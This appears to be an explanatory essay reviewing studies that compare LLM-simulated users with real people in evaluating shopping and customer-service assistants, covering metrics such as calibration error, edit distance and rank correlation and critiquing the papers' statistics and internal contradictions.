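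One is the pop-ups that the extension could show each time a person clicked a recommended product or a related question, asking why they had clicked. A few of these interruptions could be enough to make such clicks feel like a nuisance. The twins had no equivalent in the procedure that Sun and colleagues describe, so the study itself may have discouraged the clicks that it found people making less often than the twins. The human figure for related questions is unreliable in any case, because it amounts to about ten clicks in 80 sessions, and the large standard deviation implies that most of them came from a few sessions.

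The other reason is that people clicked more on things other than recommended products and related questions, roughly ten times per session compared with three for the twins. Recommended products and related questions together account for about 2.7 of the twins' 5.6 clicks, or nearly half, but only 1.3 of people's 11.7, or about a ninth. Sun and colleagues don't break down the other clicks. Some were surely on photos, reviews and size menus, and others could have been on products that people found without Rufus. The twins explored more of what the assistant suggested, but they didn't necessarily look at more products overall.

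Bhatia's article supports this doubt. It reports that people misclicked, looked at things they didn't intend to buy and browsed beyond their budget, while the twins were methodical and stayed on task. Wang calls current simulated users too obedient. The lack of misclicks needs no psychological explanation, though, because UXAgent selects a button by its name rather than by moving a mouse.

To compare whole sessions, Sun and colleagues turned each one into a sequence of labeled actions and calculated the Levenshtein distance, also called the edit distance. This is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other. Here is a made-up pair:

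| Person | Twin | Edit |
|---|---|---|
| Ask Rufus | Ask Rufus | None |
| | Click a related question | Insertion |
| Click a product | Click a product | None |
| Read reviews | Click a product | Substitution |
| Add to cart | Add to cart | None |

Two edits turn the person's sequence into the twin's. Researchers usually divide the number of edits by the length of the longer sequence, here five, so that long sessions don't automatically look more different. The normalized distance is 2/5, or 0.4, on a scale from 0 for identical sequences to 1 for sequences with nothing in common.

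The real pairs averaged 0.89, with a standard deviation of 0.06. Only about one in ten actions in the longer sequence lined up with an action in the other. The small spread means hardly any twin came close to its person.

Some of the 0.89 distance between people's steps and their twins' may be an artifact of the logging. If the sequences contained every logged event, a typical person's had 27 steps and a typical twin's had 10. Matching them would take at least 17 insertions, so the distance would be at least 17/27, or 0.63, even if the twin did everything in the right order. The paper's examples of steps are broader actions, such as asking a follow-up question or clicking on reviews, so the effect could be smaller. Two people given the same task might also be far apart, which Sun and colleagues could have measured by comparing people with each other in their existing data. Without that comparison,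 the 0.89 shows that twins don't retrace their own person's steps, but not that their steps are unlike those of shoppers in general.

### Ratings and comments

People rated their satisfaction with their purchases higher than the twins did, averaging 4.5 out of 5 against 3.97. The difference is statistically significant, with a rough 95% interval of 0.3 to 0.8 points.

The paper's conclusion contradicts its results. The conclusion says the simulated users "systematically overestimated satisfaction and helpfulness" and that people reported more trust. In the results section, the twins were less satisfied with their product than people were, and helpfulness and trust did not differ significantly. The results should take precedence because they include the numbers, and Bhatia's article also reports that people were more satisfied. The conclusion may be left over from an earlier expectation, since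 Sun and colleagues' methods section gives inflated satisfaction ratings as an example of what their tests might detect.

The paper has a similar contradiction about whether Rufus is better than ordinary search. The two groups differed significantly, but a section heading reports that the twins preferred Rufus more strongly, while the paragraph beneath it reports that people did. The written comments fit the heading better, because the twins repeatedly praised Rufus over manual search, while several people missed being able to browse. But comments are weak evidence about an average rating, so this result is best left out of the count.

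Twins and people did not differ significantly (p > 0.1) on the remaining ratings named in the text: trust, helpfulness, enjoyment, coherence and how well Rufus's replies matched the request. This does not show that twins and people agree, because the comparison could easily miss a modest gap in trust. If the trust ratings had a standard deviation of about 1 point, which is common on a five-point scale, the 95% interval would extend 0.3 points to either side of the difference Sun and colleagues observed.

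These tests also ignore the pairing of people with their twins. Sun and colleagues say they use paired t-tests, which look at the difference within each pair, but the significant results they cite come from Welch's t-test, which treats people and twins as two unrelated groups. They don't report whether people's ratings correlate with their twins' ratings, so we don't know whether the shoppers who rated Rufus lowest had the twins that rated it lowest. Reproducing such differences between individuals is the main thing a digital twin could add to a generic simulated user.

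The twins' satisfaction ratings varied less than people's, with a standard deviation of 0.59 compared with 0.91. People's ratings averaged 4.5, so most people must have given a 5 while a few gave a much lower rating. The twins' ratings were mostly around 4. The twins were less enthusiastic than the typical shopper, but they also included fewer of the unhappy customers from whom a design team learns most.

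The twins' comments show the same lack of complaints. Both groups liked how quickly Rufus found and organized products. One participant compared it to having a personal shopper, and a twin praised its "curated, categorized recommendations". But people also described what annoyed them. Rufus showed one shopper men's clothes after getting her gender wrong, and another participant had the opposite problem while looking for a wedding outfit. Some objected that the chat displayed fewer options than a normal search. Some people looked forward to using AI assistants in the future, and others worried about being manipulated. The twins rarely mentioned frustration, a loss of control or manipulation, and mostly expected to rely on such assistants more.

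The twins did not necessarily overlook these problems. Rufus may never have mistaken a twin's gender, in which case the twin had nothing to report. Only reading the twins' conversations could show whether Rufus treated them better or they overlooked its mistakes. The question also asked for a time when Rufus was helpful or frustrating, so the twins could answer it in full by describing a helpful moment.

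The complaint about too few options is different, because the chat window has the same layout for everyone. Every twin used the window, but hardly any objected. A twin receives the page only as text, so it can't see how little fits on the screen. A designer who relied only on the twins would have read that Rufus was more efficient than manual search, and would probably have left the window unchanged.

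## People taking the simulated customer's place in a customer-service benchmark

τ-bench gives researchers much more control than the Rufus study did, because it has written instructions, a single correct outcome for each task, and automatic scoring. In the Rufus study, each shopper and her twin had separate conversations with an unpredictable assistant, and no purchase was right or wrong. With τ-bench, researchers can replace the simulated customer with a person who gets the same instruction and keep everything else the same. Any change in the assistant's success rate is then due to either the customer or chance.

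In 2026, two teams had people take the simulated customer's place in a customer-service benchmark. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues published *Lost in Simulation* in January, and Zhou, Sun and colleagues published *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* in March.

| | Seshadri and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
| Tasks | 18 retail | 115 retail, 50 airline |
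| People | About 350, in the US, India, Kenya and Nigeria | 451, in the US |
| Conversations with people | About 1,400 | 495 |
| Simulated users | GPT-4o in the main comparison | 31 models |
| Ratings of the experience | None | Eight questions |

### Success rates, group by group

Seshadri and colleagues first used only simulated customers. They kept GPT-4o as the assistant on all 115 retail tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The assistant succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A company that switched simulated customers between two tests could mistake the 9-point difference for an improvement in its assistant.

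To get tasks of varying difficulty for the comparison with people, the researchers ran the benchmark five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They then picked three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five. The average success rate with simulated users on these 18 tasks is therefore 50%. With the US participants, it was 45.2%.

A gap of under 5 points looks reassuring, but errors in opposite directions partly cancel in an average. Calibration error prevents this by taking the size of the gap in each group of tasks and ignoring its sign:

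calibration error = Σ wᵢ × |hᵢ − sᵢ|

Here hᵢ is the assistant's success rate with people on group i, sᵢ is its success rate with simulated users, and wᵢ is the group's share of the human conversations. These were the two worst groups:

| Simulated runs | Success with simulated users | Success with people | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 succeeded | 0% | 30.8% | 30.8 |
| 3 of 5 succeeded | 60% | 39.0% | 21.0 |

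With equal weights, the calibration error for this pair is 0.5 × 30.8 + 0.5 × 21.0 = 25.9 points. If the two gaps kept their signs, they would partly cancel and average only 4.9 points. The calibration error over all six groups was 15.1 points, so the other four must have averaged roughly 10. The overall averages also imply that the assistant did worse with people in nearly all of those four groups.

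### Whether the sorting creates the gap

Some of this error could come from how the researchers sorted the tasks. An extreme result in a few trials is usually partly luck, so later trials tend to be less extreme, an effect called regression to the mean. If the assistant succeeds at a task 30% of the time, whoever the customer is, it will still fail five times in a row with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17%, and the task will land in the 0% group. When people then try the task, the assistant succeeds 30% of the time, and the study records a 30-point gap even though the simulated and human customers are equally difficult.

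Seshadri and colleagues are exposed to this problem because they used the same five runs to sort the tasks and to calculate the simulated success rates. In an appendix, they repeated the five runs with a prompt that asked for less politeness, and 11 of the 18 tasks changed groups. They read this as sensitivity to the prompt, but with only five runs per task, luck alone would produce roughly as many changes. A task with a true success rate of 50% has only a one-in-four chance of getting the same number of successes in both sets of five runs, and a task with a rate of 80% has about a one-in-three chance.

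Luck can't easily explain why the 60% group fell to 39% with people, however. On a second try, results regress toward the average of the pool that the tasks came from. GPT-4o averaged about 68% over all 115 retail tasks, so the group's result should have stayed the same or risen slightly. The gap may still be partly noise, since the 60% comes from only 15 simulated conversations and has a margin of error of about 25 points either way.

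So the underestimate on the hardest tasks is the more doubtful of the two findings. Sorting the tasks with one set of runs and measuring success with another would have shown whether it is real.

Zhou and colleagues came closer to that. They defined a task's difficulty as the assistant's average success across all 31 simulated users, so one model's chance results hardly affect the label. They also compared groups of people with each other and found a calibration error of 8.1 points, which isn't zero because every chance difference counts as error. Among the simulated users, Claude 3.7 Sonnet also scored 8.1, GPT-4o 9.6, GPT-5.1 17.2, and the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo 33.9.

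It is hard to say how bad 15.1 is without a human baseline of this kind. Seshadri and colleagues could have estimated one by splitting their participants into two halves.

### Dialect, age and country

Among American participants, the assistant succeeded in 50.6% of tasks for White people who described their everyday English as Standard American English, and in 39.4% for Black people who described theirs as African American Vernacular English. The gap remained after Seshadri and colleagues adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The gap was widest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% against 33.4%, though the second figure comes from only 22 people.

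The calibration error was 11.7 for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. These figures partly repeat the success rates because the study compares every group with the same simulated results, so a group with which the assistant does badly will usually also be far from the simulated figure. On overall success, the simulated customer was a good stand-in for a speaker of Standard American English (50% against 50.6%) but a poor one for a speaker of African American Vernacular English.

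The assistant took the right action with the wrong details, such as exchanging a lamp for the wrong model, in 39.0% of conversations with speakers of African American Vernacular English and 25.2% with speakers of Standard American English. A test that used only the standard simulated customer would miss this gap. Dialect may not be the cause of the gap. The study recruited by race and dialect together, and the usual counts from the logs were similar for both groups, which averaged about 15 turns per conversation and 12.5 words per turn and were polite about equally often.

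Outside the US, the study covered only people aged 18 to 34:

| Participants aged 18 to 34 | Assistant's success | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 |

The differences in success between countries were not statistically significant, but with about 40 people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The two columns need to be read separately because the assistant did better with Indian participants than with Kenyans or Nigerians, even though the simulated results were further from the real ones for India.

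Seshadri and colleagues tested whether giving the simulated customer a persona, such as Ramesh from Mumbai, would reduce calibration error. The error fell by 7.9 points for India, rose by 8.6 points for Kenya and hardly changed for Nigeria. They re-sorted the tasks after each change to the simulated customer, so differences this large could be mostly due to chance.

### Similar length, different manners

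As with Rufus, the simulated customer's totals were close to those of people, but its behavior differed. GPT-4o's conversations averaged 16.2 turns, compared with about 15 for Americans, and it wrote 13.4 words per turn, compared with about 12.5. But it used words such as "please" and "thank you" in 39.2% of its turns, compared with 19.9% for people, and asked questions about twice as often. The assistant was more polite to it in return.

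The failures differed as well. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind and decided who was at fault:

| At fault | Simulated customer | Human customer |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 48.9% | 24.5% |
| Customer | 40.0% | 62.2% |
| Both | 2.2% | 11.1% |
| Other | 8.9% | 2.2% |

With samples this small, the 22-point difference in customer errors is barely statistically significant. If it is real, it matters a great deal for usability work, because a design team wants to know where customers misunderstand the assistant, answer half a question or give up on part of their request. A team that tested only with simulated customers would focus on the assistant's own mistakes.

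### Four dimensions of behavior and one index

To measure differences in manner more systematically, Zhou and colleagues sorted about 20 countable features of a customer's messages into four dimensions. Communication style includes length and politeness. Information pattern covers how much the customer reveals and how early. Clarification covers questions and expressions of doubt, and error reaction covers frustration, accusations and changes of strategy.

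For each feature, they compared the rate M among simulated users with the rate H among people, using the Sørensen–Dice coefficient:

Dice = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's turns were three words or shorter, compared with 29.0% of people's. The score is 100 × 2 × 1.0 / (1.0 + 29.0), or 6.7 out of 100. Here are some other features, with scores calculated from the published rates:

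| Dimension | Feature | Simulated | People | Dice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Polite turns | 49.0% (GPT-4o) | 15.3% | 47.6 |
| Information pattern | Order numbers, email addresses and similar, per turn | 4.8 (UserLM-8B) | 2.6 | 70.3 |
| Clarification | Turns that express doubt | 14.6% (GPT-4o) | 7.3% | 66.7 |
| Error reaction | Turns that change strategy | 19.1% (GPT-4o) | 8.4% | 61.1 |

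The coefficient depends only on the ratio between the two rates. A simulated user that does something twice as often as people scores 66.7 whether the rates are 80% and 40% or 2% and 1%, so rare behaviors count as much as common ones. The error-reaction dimension can include phrases that weren't reactions to errors, because software searched all of the customer's turns for certain words and phrases without checking whether the assistant had just made an error.

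In one transcript, the assistant asked a participant for identification, and the whole reply was "Daiki Johnson 80273". On the same task, GPT-4o wrote complete sentences, volunteered that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns, while the person took eight. In another task, the assistant pulled up the wrong flight booking. The person repeated "Wrong reservation", while GPT-4o apologized and suggested something else the assistant could do.

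The User-Sim Index combines all this into one number from 0 to 100. It averages the four behavior scores with two others, which are 100 minus the calibration error and a score for agreement with people's ratings. DeepSeek-V3.1 did best:

(45.1 + 86.6 + 74.5 + 87.6 + 88.1 + 74.3) / 6 = 76.0

People compared with other people scored 92.7. DeepSeek-V3.1 fell furthest behind people on communication style, scoring 45.1 against their 87.4, and came close on error reaction, with 87.6 against 93.5.

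Most simulated customers were also easier to serve. The assistant succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with a simulated user, which Zhou and colleagues call an "easy mode". With the four models trained specifically to imitate people, the success rate was below 63.6%, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to those models' trouble following the instructions. A simulated user that is both too cooperative and too confused could therefore match the human success rate, because the two errors would offset each other.

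### What people thought of the assistant

After each conversation, participants in Zhou and colleagues' study rated the assistant, and language models answered the same questions. GPT-5.1, whose agreement with people was about average, gave higher ratings than participants did for how human the assistant seemed (by 1.11 on a three-point scale) and for willingness to use it again (by 0.83 on a five-point scale). It rated task completion slightly lower, by 0.15.

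The paper calls these the ratings of simulated users, but it also says that people and models rated the same conversations. GPT-5.1 therefore apparently read a conversation that a person had had and rated it as a third party. In a later test with a different assistant, the models' scores for rating agreement were identical to the decimal, which fits this interpretation. Someone who only reads a transcript hasn't waited for replies or typed a name twice, so some of the generosity in GPT-5.1's ratings may come from not having taken part. The ratings are weak evidence of how it would rate a conversation of its own.

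The score for agreement between people, 97.4, also looks too high for individual ratings, since three strangers who each have their own conversation rarely agree that closely. It may come from comparing averages, in which case the human total of 92.7 is slightly too high.

Participants' ratings also give reason to doubt τ-bench's automatic score. When the software recorded a failure, participants judged the task a success 70.6% of the time, and when it recorded a success, they judged the task unsuccessful or only partly successful 33% of the time. The statistical association between the two verdicts was 0.168 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ratings of efficiency, smoothness and overall quality were almost the same for recorded successes and failures.

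The participants may have been wrong in some cases, because a customer sees the chat but not the database and may leave happy after the assistant has sent her refund to the wrong card. The software also gives full marks when the assistant correctly refuses a request that company policy forbids, which a customer may well not call a success. Some τ-bench tasks also have faulty answer keys. In any case, a simulated user that reproduced the automatic success rate perfectly would still reveal little about whether customers felt well served.

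### An attempted repair

Zhou and colleagues tried to correct these faults by changing the prompt. In 50 tasks, they instructed GPT-5-mini, which played the customer, to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors.

| Measure | People | Standard prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite turns | 11.0% | 44.0% | 28.0% |
| Words in the first two turns | 32.0% | 43.0% | 38.0% |
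| Turns that express doubt | 6.0% | 7.0% | 13.0% |
| Turns with a long dash | 1.7% | 59.0% | 73.0% |
| Turns that show emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Turns that change strategy | 12.0% | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| Calibration error | – | 18 | 29 |
| User-Sim Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

GPT-5-mini became less polite and less hasty with information, but it expressed too much doubt and showed less emotion, despite the instruction about frustration. The index exaggerates some of these changes. For example, emotional turns fell from 1.3% to 0.7%, a difference of about one turn in 170, but this lowered the score for that feature by 30 points. The increase in calibration error is more serious because it concerns how often the assistant succeeded.

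*CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) later found the same trade-off with more elaborate methods. The study reused 483 of the human conversations, kept GPT-5.2 as the assistant, and compared the plain simulated customer with versions that imitate real people's habits. With GPT-5.4 Mini as the customer, the plain version came within 9 points of the human success rate. One method of generating personas made the conversations look much more natural but widened the gap to 22 points. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, every method that added a persona made the success rate less accurate. Kantharuban and Mueller's own method improved accuracy on one of the three models, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, where it cut the gap from 21 points to 12.

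A simulated customer that writes like a person may therefore still be easier or harder to serve than a person. Researchers who care about completion rates need to check those rates directly, as well as how realistic the writing is.

### Where the two studies differ

The studies seem to disagree about how wordy simulated customers are. Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated and human customers wrote turns of similar length, while Zhou and colleagues call simulated customers too wordy. Both studies used GPT-4o as the customer. One likely reason for the difference is that the first study reports averages and the second also counts very short turns. A person who answers "yes" three times and then writes 47 words averages 12.5 words per turn, about the same as a model that writes 12 or 13 words every time. The studies also used different assistants, and an assistant that often asks for confirmation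 will get more one-word answers.

The two studies also differ on the direction of the error in success rates. In the first, simulated customers produced success rates that were too low on hard tasks and too high on moderate ones. In the second, general-purpose models playing the customer mostly produced rates that were too high. The overall averages agree more closely, since the assistant in the first study also did slightly worse with Americans than with GPT-4o. The studies disagree mainly on the hardest tasks, where regression to the mean alone could have produced the first study's result.

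### Customers who are playing a part

The people in both studies, like the models, were playing a role. None of them owned the air purifier or needed the flight. Seshadri and colleagues told participants that their goal was to complete every request in the instruction, and Zhou and colleagues asked theirs to act as the customer it described. Chen (2026) points out in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* that a person with an assigned goal never really decides whether to go through with it. The design therefore can't test whether simulated users give up when real customers would, or whether they want the same things.

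Role-playing could bias the comparison in either direction. A participant with nothing to lose may skim the instruction and leave out half of it, which would inflate the share of failures caused by the customer. They may also stay calmer than someone whose money is at stake, which would make the models' lack of frustration look less unusual than it is.

Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5 to grade how well each participant had played the part, and kept only the conversations that passed. In a check, GPT-5 rejected 6 of 40 conversations that one researcher judged acceptable. If the wrongly rejected conversations were the terse or erratic ones, the human sample has too few of them.

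In each study, people also talked to only one assistant. Zhou and colleagues reran five of the simulated users with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the assistant, and their ranking on the index barely changed. But GPT-3.5 Turbo's calibration error fell from 33.9 to 10.5, so its earlier score evidently depended heavily on which assistant it was paired with.

### Whether stronger models make better simulated users

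Zhou and colleagues compared the index with each model's score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. Among OpenAI's models, stronger ones tended to simulate customers more faithfully. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 62.1 on the index and GPT-5.1 scored 73.5. Other companies' models showed no such trend. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the far more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.0 and Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2.

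Newer models have since taken the test. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, scored several of them on a version of the index that leaves out the ratings. The older models' scores below apply the same five-part formula to the published components:

| Simulated user | Index without ratings | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.7 | 9.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 73.8 | 17.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.7 | 18.8 |
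| Claude Opus 4 | 56.4 | 13.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.3 | 20.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 74.9 | 11.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.1 | 10.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.1 | 19.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 76.4 | 11.9 |
| MIMESIS-9B | 80.2 | 6.9 |
| People | 91.8 | 8.1 |

Claude's scores have improved a lot between generations, and Gemini's have recovered most of an earlier drop. But GPT-5.5 is level with DeepSeek-V3.1, a model from 2025, and scores about 15 points below people.

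The second column needs more caution. Phan and colleagues report that the assistant succeeded 82.4% to 84.4% of the time with the three newest general models, compared with 63.6% with people. They describe the assistant in both cases as GPT-5.5, but the human figures match those that Zhou and colleagues collected with GPT-5.2, so some of the 20-point gap may reflect a better assistant. The same doubt applies to MIMESIS-9B's excellent 6.9. If GPT-5.5 would also serve people better than GPT-5.2 did, MIMESIS-9B is a more difficult customer than real people are.

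Kantharuban and Mueller's comparison avoids this problem because GPT-5.2 served both the human and the simulated customers. But the newest models it tested as customers, GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, are small and cheap, so a matched test of the strongest models is still missing.

Training has helped simulated users more than general ability has. MIMESIS-9B, a small model, was trained on human conversations and then in customer-support scenarios to show 13 awkward habits, such as changing its requirements halfway through. In *OdysSim*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained another small model on 21.4 million interactions, and it scored 93.2 on error reaction, compared with 93.5 for people. Some of these researchers had also devised the index, but the model had not been trained on τ-bench.

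The strongest models still make the familiar mistakes when they simulate users outside customer service. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* compared simulated users with real chatbot conversations. Only 10.2% of GPT-5.6 Sol's conversations passed as human on at least one of three automatic detectors, the best result for a model given only a prompt. People revealed 56% of what they wanted in their first message, while GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Pro revealed 70% to 77%.

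The best model also depends on the measure. *UXBench Pro* (2026) tested twelve models against real users' messages. Claude Opus 4.8 was closest to people in how often it repeated itself but only moderately close in style.

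## Whether simulated users can tell a good assistant from a bad one

A design team often has two versions of an assistant and wants to know which to release. For that decision, a simulated user can misjudge how well each version does, as long as it misjudges both by about the same amount. Bernard and Balog (2024), in *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access*, illustrate this with made-up performance scores:

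| | Assistant A | Assistant B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| First simulated user | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Second simulated user | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

Both simulated users rank the better assistant higher, but the first makes a modest improvement look much larger than it is. The second's scores are both 0.05 too high, so the error cancels when the team subtracts one from the other.

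When simulated users are used to compare two assistants, their errors don't cancel if the errors depend on the assistant. A simulated user with endless patience will overrate a bad assistant more than a good one, because a good assistant gives people little reason for impatience. The measured gap between the two then shrinks, perhaps to nothing. Simulated users that match people on a single assistant, such as Rufus, may therefore still fail to tell two apart. Testing whether they can requires at least two assistants and people who have used them.

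### A deliberately bad shopping assistant

Meshi and colleagues compared a good assistant with a bad one in ConvApparel, their collection of conversations about shopping for clothes. It contains 4,146 conversations by 897 paid participants. Software sent about 80% of the shopping tasks to the good assistant and the rest to the bad one, without telling participants which one they had. Meshi and colleagues explain that participants did know they were trying a prototype that might work poorly, which may have made them more forgiving than real customers.

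The bad assistant was prompted to misread a keyword slightly, dwell on the least important requirement and add irrelevant fun facts, and its product search used only part of the information about each item. When a simulated shopper asked for comfortable sneakers, the assistant asked about the shopper's experience with a type of foam sole and mentioned that the first sneakers were called plimsolls.

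After each task, participants went back through the conversation and ticked what they had felt at each turn. They also rated the conversation as a whole.

| Participants' own ratings | Helpful assistant | Bad assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| Frustrated | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Confused | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Conversation felt natural | 0.59 | 0.49 |

The figures appear to be the shares of turns or conversations for which people ticked the box. The differences in satisfaction and frustration are significant (p < 0.001). But even the bad assistant frustrated people only 16% of the time, so a simulated user that was always or never frustrated with it would be unrealistic.

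The two assistants differed less clearly in how many recommendations people accepted than in how people felt. Meshi and colleagues report that the difference in accepted recommendations was not significant, but also that the overall acceptance rate fell by 10.8%. With roughly 3,300 conversations for one assistant and 830 for the other, a fall of 10.8 percentage points would be significant whatever the starting rate, so the two statements probably describe different measures. If simulated users reproduced only outcomes and not feelings, a test would need many more sessions to detect the difference between the assistants.

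Three kinds of simulated shopper then talked to each assistant 300 times. One had only a prompt, one had a prompt and retrieved examples of human conversations, and one was a fine-tuned model. In the hardest test, the examples and training data came only from the helpful assistant, so the bad one was new to all three. The shoppers with examples or fine-tuning accepted fewer recommendations, asked for clarification more often and sounded more frustrated, as people had. The shopper with only a prompt stayed polite and patient, even though its prompt included permission to quit and a reminder that a fruitless search makes people's emotions more negative.

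To measure how close each shopper came to people, Meshi and colleagues used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is 0 for two identical distributions and 1 for two that don't overlap. For conversation length, it is the largest gap, at any turn, between the share of people and the share of simulated shoppers who have finished by then. These are the distances with the bad assistant:

| Measure | Prompt only | Example-fed | Fine-tuned |
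|---|---|---|---|
| Number of turns | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| Words written | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| Statements of preference | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Recommendations accepted | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Recommendations rejected | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

Two random groups of people, both using the helpful assistant, differed by at most 0.10 on every measure. According to the paper's text, the shopper given examples was a closer match than the fine-tuned one on 8 of 11 measures, but in the paper's table the fine-tuned shopper is the closer match on 8 of 11.

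The number of turns was the worst match for all three, unlike in the Rufus study, where message counts could vary only a little. ConvApparel's shoppers could continue as long as they liked, and most people stopped within three turns.

On 10 of 11 measures, the simulated shopper fine-tuned without data from the bad assistant matched people's behavior with that assistant at least as well as the version fine-tuned with such data. This is hard to explain, but chance differences between training runs may be responsible. If so, small gaps between the methods are also weak evidence that one is better.

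The difference between the assistants was also extreme, because one was sabotaged on purpose. Companies usually compare two versions that are both designed to help, which is much harder, and the prompted shopper had trouble even with the easier comparison.

The simulated shoppers were still easy to tell from humans, even though they adapted to the bad assistant. Meshi and colleagues trained a language model to distinguish human conversations from simulated ones, which raised its accuracy from 57% to 99%. It gave the simulated conversations an average probability of 0.004 of being human. A simple program that counted words and word pairs reached 92%, so vocabulary alone was nearly enough to tell the two apart.

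The fine-tuned shopper still resembled people more closely than the prompted one did. A detector trained only on the prompted shopper's conversations classified about 96% of the fine-tuned shopper's conversations as human, while a detector trained on the fine-tuned shopper's conversations identified nearly all of the prompted shopper's as simulated. Meshi and colleagues mention flawless grammar and predictable turn-taking among the signs of a simulated shopper. These traits would not necessarily change which assistant a simulated shopper prefers.

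### Reading satisfaction from a transcript

A language model estimated the simulated shoppers' frustration from their transcripts. Meshi and colleagues could check such estimates because ConvApparel contains the human participants' own ratings. They had a model read the human conversations and estimate how each participant had felt, then asked other people to do the same.

The ratings were compared using Kendall's τ, which measures how closely two raters agree on the order of conversations. Leaving ties aside, τ is the share of conversation pairs that both raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

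| Ratings compared | Satisfaction | Frustration |
|---|---|---|
| Model reader and participant | 0.165 | 0.168 |
| Human reader and participant | 0.155 | 0.12 |
| Model reader and human reader | 0.579 | 0.485 |

A τ of 0.165 means the model and the participants agreed on which of two conversations was more satisfying about 58% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The model and the human readers agreed about 79% of the time. So the model read transcripts about as well as people did, but neither could tell much about how satisfied the participants had been. Some of the disagreement with participants may come from the rating format, since participants ticked boxes while the model used scales from 1 to 5.

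Researchers often validate a model's ratings by comparing them with human readers' ratings. In ConvApparel, the model's ratings would have passed that check and still been a poor measure of any one participant's experience. The model's and readers' ratings could have agreed because both were based on the same visible signs, such as a curt reply, and both missed the annoyance of a shopper who wrote "thanks".

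The model's ratings were more accurate when averaged across all conversations. On average, it correctly rated the helpful assistant as more satisfying and less frustrating than the bad one, although it exaggerated the difference. Ratings that are nearly useless for one conversation can therefore identify the better of two assistants, provided that the errors do not all favor the same one. A team that took the size of the difference literally would overestimate how much better that assistant is.

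### Ranking nine assistants

Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) tested such averages on more assistants in *SimulatorArena*. They collected 909 conversations between 107 people and nine assistants, about half on math tutoring and half on writing a document. Participants picked a problem or topic that interested them, worked with the assistant for over 20 minutes on average, and rated the interaction from 1 to 10.

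GPT-4o then played each person in a new conversation on the same task with the same assistant. A separate GPT-4o rater, not the simulated user, read each conversation and scored the assistant. The study therefore tests whether a model reading simulated conversations reaches the same verdicts on the assistants as the people who used them.

Dou and colleagues measured agreement with Spearman's ρ, which compares two rankings and is 1 when they are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. The headline figures of 0.77 for tutoring and 0.70 for documents don't refer to individual conversations. They come from 27 group averages, one for each combination of the nine assistants with three levels of difficulty or three types of document. The same ratings give very different results at other levels:

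| Persona given to the simulated user | Single conversations | 27 groups | Nine assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring: none | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.97 |
| Tutoring: interaction style | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Documents: none | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Documents: message length only | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Documents: full persona | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.37 |

The personas, which the paper calls user profiles, could include several kinds of detail. In tutoring, interaction style helped most, meaning how thoroughly someone answers, how often they ask for clarification, and similar habits. In the document task, the best result that Dou and colleagues highlight came from a full persona, which adds writing style and preferences about the document, such as its tone. But a simulated user given only a target range for message length did just as well there. Writing style alone, such as spelling and punctuation,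 hardly helped in either task.

The personas may also have made the test easier. GPT-4o extracted them from the same conversations that the simulated users were supposed to reproduce, and the interaction style in a persona includes signs of confidence and emotion. If a student struggled with a bad tutor, the persona would describe a confused student who often asks for help. The simulated student might then struggle with the same tutor partly because of its persona. A team testing a new assistant has no such conversations from which to extract personas.

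Simulated users also ranked the nine tutors almost perfectly without any persona (ρ = 0.97). The two rankings differed by just two swaps between neighbors. With interaction style added, ρ was 0.88, so the detail that helped at the level of the 27 groups didn't help rank the tutors.

The low figures for the document assistants are partly due to the human ratings. People gave seven of the nine assistants averages between 8.45 and 8.82, while the other two, weak models from Microsoft's Phi-3 family, averaged 7.45 and 5.92. When two people wrote about the same topic with the same assistant, their ratings differed by more than one point 42% of the time. The order of the top seven is therefore mostly chance, and even a perfect simulated user would have trouble reproducing it. The simulated users couldn't put those seven in the same order as people did, but they did pick out the two weak models.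 With the full persona, Pearson's correlation, which takes account of the size of the gaps as well as the order, was 0.93.

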